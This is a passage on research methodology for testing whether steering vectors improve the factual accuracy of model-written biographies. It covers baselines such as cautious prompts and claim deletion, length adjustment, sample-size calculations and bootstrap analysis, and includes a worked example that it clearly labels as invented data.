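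In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) give a suitable cautious prompt for biographies. It tells the model to "Include only facts you are confident are correct" and to omit uncertain details. They used this prompt for every biography, so their results do not show how much it changes the answers. The full prompt also calls for a concise biography in short sentences and includes an example about Albert Einstein. For a steering test, it is better to add only the sentences about confidence to the ordinary prompt, because the request for brevity would also change the answers.

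The instruction may not work on a small model. *Factuality on Demand* told Mistral-7B to give only information it was 90% confident in, and the share of biographies with at least 90% correct claims fell from 5.5% to 3.8%. The drop amounts to about three of 183 biographies, which is weak evidence of harm and no sign of a benefit. If the instruction changes neither the number of claims nor their precision, this arm does not show whether steering is better than caution. When prompting does work, steering may not improve on it. Deshpande and colleagues steered models toward bad behaviour to make training examples for detectors, and only 41 of 136 steering configurations led to a better detector than prompting did.

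**The cut-down answers.** For each prompt, researchers delete claims from the unsteered answer until it has as many as the steered one. This needs no new text or verdicts, since they can delete claims from the scored list. Three ways of choosing the claims are useful:

- Deleting at random leaves expected precision unchanged and represents shortening without judgement.
- Deleting from the end represents stopping early.
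- Deleting the claims in which the model has least confidence represents selective omission.

*Factuality on Demand* measures the last of these by showing the model each claim with the question "Is this statement True or False?" and comparing the probabilities of the two replies.

Tian and colleagues' procedure can produce the refitted vector for this arm, using data about people who do not appear in the test. The vector's strength needs tuning on a separate set of biographies, using a score that counts correct claims. The final test needs a different scorer, because otherwise the vector could score well by matching the first scorer's mistakes. If this vector adds correct claims and the TruthfulQA vector does not, the TruthfulQA vector probably failed because of its training questions. If neither does, better training data of this kind is unlikely to be enough for that model and method.

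### What to record for each prompt

The averages can hide what steering did, so researchers should publish these figures for every prompt in every arm:

- the number of correct, wrong and undecided claims, with hedged claims counted separately in each group;
- the length in words, and whether the answer reached the token limit;
- whether the model answered, declined or wrote nonsense;
- precision, calculated once with undecided claims counted as wrong and once without them;
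- how many facts on a fixed list the answer states, contradicts or omits;
- how well known the subject is.

Someone should draw up the list of facts before seeing any answers and use the same list for every arm of the test. For Mary I, the list would include how she returned to the line of succession.

Emmenegger and colleagues' labelling instructions are a useful starting point for classifying claims. They label each line true, false, neutral or refusal, so a polite introduction or an admission of ignorance does not count as an error. But they require every factual line to be either true or false, and define a false line as one the Wikipedia article contradicts. A steering test also needs an "undecided" label for claims that the article neither supports nor contradicts, because none of the four labels fits them.

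A test should report the average number of claims both with refusals counted as zero and with refusals excluded, because the first count alone can make different methods look alike. Emmenegger and colleagues compared a method that deletes doubtful claims from an answer with their own, which samples whole answers and either keeps a confident one or refuses to answer. At intermediate levels of strictness, the two methods gave roughly the same number of claims per prompt when refusals counted as zero. When refusals were excluded, the second method's answers had substantially more claims, because the claims it lost were concentrated in the hardest subjects.

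A short calculation separates refusals from shorter answers. Let *r* be the share of prompts answered and *L* the average number of claims in an answer, so that *N* = *rL* is the number of claims per prompt. With 0 for unsteered and 1 for steered:

*N*₁ − *N*₀ = *r*₀(*L*₁ − *L*₀) + *L*₀(*r*₁ − *r*₀) + (*r*₁ − *r*₀)(*L*₁ − *L*₀)

The first term is the effect of changing the length of answers, the second is the effect of answering more or fewer prompts, and the third is the interaction between the two changes. For the ITI biographies that Zhang, Cui and colleagues scored, these are −1.84, +2.01 and −0.22 claims, so shorter biographies and fewer refusals almost cancelled out. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) includes a similar calculation for models that answer questions about images. Shorter answers explained at least 98% of each gap in length, and refusals explained at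 most 1.8%.

Evaluators can group results by how well known each person is, using Wikipedia page views as a rough measure. The grouping is worth the effort because the expression and caution hypotheses predict different results for moderately known and obscure people.

### Asking about the missing claims

When a correct claim disappears from a steered biography, the model may still be able to produce the fact, or steering may have made it inaccessible. Short questions can distinguish these cases. Suppose the unsteered biography of Elin Marsh, an invented botanist, correctly says that she joined Kew Gardens in 1958, and the steered biography omits this fact. Researchers then ask the steered and unsteered models, each in a fresh conversation, "In what year did Elin Marsh join Kew Gardens?"

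| Unsteered reply | Steered reply | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 1958 | The steered biography withheld a fact the model could state |
| 1958 | Declines | Steering makes the model cautious even on a direct question |
| 1958 | Another year | Steering interferes with recalling the fact |
| Another year | Another year | The original claim was a lucky guess, or depended on the surrounding text |

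The questions must not contain their answers, and researchers should sample several replies to each. They should also ask about claims that the steered biography kept. If the steered model answers only 80% of those questions correctly, a score of 78% on the missing claims is no sign of interference.

The same questions also help interpret wrong claims that disappeared. If the unsteered model gives the right year when asked directly, steering could have corrected the date in the biography but removed it instead. If the model gives a wrong year every time, it may have had no correct date to recall.

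Researchers can ask each question both in a fresh conversation and after the model's own biography, cut off where the claim is missing. Goyal and Daumé III (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered models to follow a supplied text even when it contradicted what they had learned in training. The steered models still answered accurately from their own knowledge when the prompt contained no text, but they were more easily misled by irrelevant or misleading text. Similarly, a steered model might give the right date in a fresh conversation but the wrong one after several sentences of its own biography.

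### Matching claim counts and lengths

Cutting the unsteered answer to the same number of claims as the steered one makes their precision comparable, because the answer with higher precision then also has more correct claims. If steering only matches deletion by confidence, a simple filter would have done as well. If steering keeps more correct claims than that filter, it may be correcting errors or just choosing better what to omit. A filter can't add correct claims, so if steered answers average more correct claims than the full unsteered answers, the steered model is stating some that the unsteered answers lacked, though these might be trivial or vague.

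A curve allows more comparisons than a single matched count. To draw it, researchers can delete claims from the unsteered answers, starting with the least confident and going from none deleted to nearly all, and plot precision against the number of correct claims left. They can then plot the steered answers as a point on the same graph. A point above the curve means the steered answers have higher precision for the same number of correct claims, and a point beyond the curve's right-hand end means they contain more correct claims than the uncut unsteered answers.

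*Factuality on Demand* uses curves of this kind to compare ways of controlling the factuality of biographies. Mistral-7B was trained on biographies of 450 people, with the lowest-confidence claims removed until the rest met a precision target. The model then wrote about 183 other people with the target in the prompt. The table gives the share of biographies that met each target.

| Method | 80% correct | 90% correct | 100% correct |
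|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Instruction only | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Instruction after training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

Only about five more biographies met the 80% target after training than before. About 43 met the 100% target after training, and none did before. A very short biography is much easier to get entirely right, which could explain why more biographies met the strictest target than the middle one. The table alone doesn't show whether a biography was short and safe or detailed and accurate.

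At a precision of about 90%, biographies from the trained model contained more claims than those from the untrained model with the same instruction, although the paper describes the two models' curves as close. The paper measures information by counting all claims, correct or not. A steering test should plot only correct claims, so that added errors don't count as more information.

#### Adjusting for length

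Statistical adjustment is another way to compare answers of different lengths, but it can mislead. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) tested a system that answers questions from retrieved passages. The system answered the same 50 questions under instructions to be concise, neutral or detailed, with the same passages and model each time. The score is the share of an answer's claims that the passages support, so it measures faithfulness to the passages, not truth. The last column adjusts the scores for the logarithm of answer length.

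| Instruction | Average tokens | Supported | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 40 | 0.823 | 0.714 |
| Neutral | 62 | 0.862 | 0.791 |
| Detailed | 249 | 0.644 | 0.824 |

Concise answers led detailed ones by 0.179 before the adjustment and trailed by 0.110 after it. Levy and colleagues conclude that concise answers appeared better entirely because they contain fewer claims to check. But making fewer claims raises the percentage supported only if the additional claims in longer answers are supported less often.

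The adjustment also assumes that length affects scores equally across all answers, but the data suggest otherwise. Length and score were almost unrelated among concise answers (a correlation of −0.06), while the correlation among detailed answers was −0.46. Wording also affects the score. In another comparison in the same paper, a longer prompt that asked the model to cite a passage for each claim scored 0.774, against 0.613 for a one-sentence answer. The rerun is good evidence that length can reverse a ranking, but it only weakly supports the size of the adjusted gap.

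For paired answers, a simpler adjustment fits a line to the differences:

score difference = *a* + *b* × difference in log length

Here *a* estimates the gain at equal length. *Separating Memory and Workflow Effects in Predicting Individual Answers* (2026) used this analysis to compare answers based on people's own words with longer answers based on a written memory of them. In both groups, about four-fifths of the small gain remained at equal length, but the confidence intervals included zero. The paper calls the analysis descriptive because the researchers did not set the length of the answers, which resulted from the method used to produce them.

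Steering can also change length and accuracy together. It is safer to control length directly by asking for about 150 words in both arms, and then to report the lengths the model actually produced. Comparing only the first 15 claims of each answer also helps, because it removes any gain from stopping early.

### How many prompts the test needs

The number of prompts depends on how much the effect varies from one prompt to another. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the paired differences and *d* the true gain. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain with the usual 5% two-sided test:

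*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *d*² = 7.84 × *s*² / *d*²

If the differences in precision have a standard deviation of 10 points, detecting a gain of 1 point takes 7.84 × 100 / 1 = 784 prompts. Detecting a gain of 2 points takes 196, a quarter as many, because the required number falls with the square of the gain. With the 120 prompts that Nguyen and colleagues used on LongFact, the chance of detecting a 1-point gain would be about 19%.

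The same formula works for correct claims. If their paired differences have a standard deviation of 5, 196 prompts are enough to detect one more correct claim per answer, and 784 are enough to detect half a claim. A pilot with about 50 prompts can measure the standard deviations assumed here. Subgroups need their own calculation. Dividing 784 people into five equal groups by how well known they are leaves about 157 in each, which is enough to detect a gain of about 2.2 points.

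Five of the six arms need scoring, because the cut-down answers reuse earlier verdicts. With 784 prompts, that makes 3,920 answers. At the prices Zhao and colleagues reported, scoring them would cost about $270 with BAFE and $1,900 with SAFE.

A paired bootstrap can then show how uncertain each difference is:

1. Make a table with one row per prompt, containing the counts from every arm.
2. Draw as many rows as there are prompts, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
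3. Recalculate the difference between arms from the drawn rows.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Drawing whole prompts matters because claims in one answer tend to be right or wrong together. Treating 784 biographies with 30 claims each as 23,520 independent observations would make the result look far too certain. Keeping the arms together for each prompt reduces the noise from differences in subject difficulty and, as Levy and colleagues point out, from the judge. It does not correct for a judge that favours the style of the steered answers, because that bias would affect every difference.

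An interval that includes zero does not prove that steering had no effect. To conclude that steering adds no useful amount of correct information, researchers should choose the smallest gain that would matter, such as half a claim, and check that the whole interval lies below that gain.

### A worked example with invented data

Suppose researchers take a vector that raised truthfulness on held-out TruthfulQA questions and test it on model-written biographies of 400 people. All the following figures are invented. Claim counts are averages per biography, precision is calculated from those averages, and the last column shows how many of ten main facts the biography states correctly.

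| Arm | Correct | Wrong | Precision | Main facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 20.0 | 10.0 | 66.7% | 6.2 |
| TruthfulQA vector | 17.6 | 6.4 | 73.3% | 5.9 |
| Random vector | 19.0 | 9.6 | 66.4% | 6.1 |
| Cautious prompt | 17.1 | 6.0 | 74.0% | 5.9 |
| Cut to 24 claims at random | 16.0 | 8.0 | 66.7% | 5.0 |
| Cut to 24 claims by confidence | 17.7 | 6.3 | 73.8% | 5.9 |
| Refitted vector | 21.0 | 7.5 | 73.7% | 6.6 |

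The two trained vectors have similar precision but very different claim counts. The TruthfulQA vector removed 2.4 correct claims (bootstrap interval 1.9 to 2.9) and 3.6 wrong ones per biography. Correct claims made up 40% of the net removals, compared with 66.7% of the original claims, so the model disproportionately dropped wrong claims. But the cautious prompt and the confidence filter did about as well, so there is little reason to use steering instead.

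The follow-up questions could still show a difference between steering and the filter. If the unsteered model answers 80% of the questions about missing correct claims and the steered model answers 77%, the steered model mostly left out facts it could still state. If the steered model answered only 45%, the omissions would reflect impaired recall as well as caution.

The refitted vector added 1.0 correct claim per biography (interval 0.5 to 1.5) and removed 2.5 wrong ones. The biographies also covered more of the main facts. If the added claims are not repeats, and dates and names are as specific as before, this is what better recall should produce.

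The next table lists the conclusion for each pattern. *R* is the share of the net removed claims that were correct. All the examples start from the same 20 correct and 10 wrong claims.

| Correct claims | Wrong claims | Further evidence | Verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | Fall or stay level | More main facts, with no increase in repeated or vague claims | Better recall | 21.0 / 7.5 |
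| Fall or stay level | Fall | *R* well below the old precision, and a better result than random cutting | Selective omission | 17.6 / 6.4 |
| Fall | Fall | *R* close to the old precision | Indiscriminate shortening | 16.0 / 8.0 |
| Fall | Rise or stay level | None needed | Damage | 17.0 / 13.0 |
| Fall | Fall | *R* clearly above the old precision | Damage | 14.0 / 9.0 |

"Rise" and "fall" mean changes whose bootstrap intervals exclude zero. If the number of correct claims stays level while the number of wrong ones falls, researchers should match the claims in the two answers before concluding that the model selectively omitted wrong claims. The model may instead have corrected some errors while dropping an equal number of correct claims, or it may have replaced wrong details with vaguer statements.

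If the counts of correct and wrong claims both rise, the steered model is writing longer answers, and the table can't show whether its recall has improved. The right comparison is then with an unsteered model asked for answers of the same length. If the steered answers still contain more correct claims and no more wrong ones, the extra length does not explain the gain.
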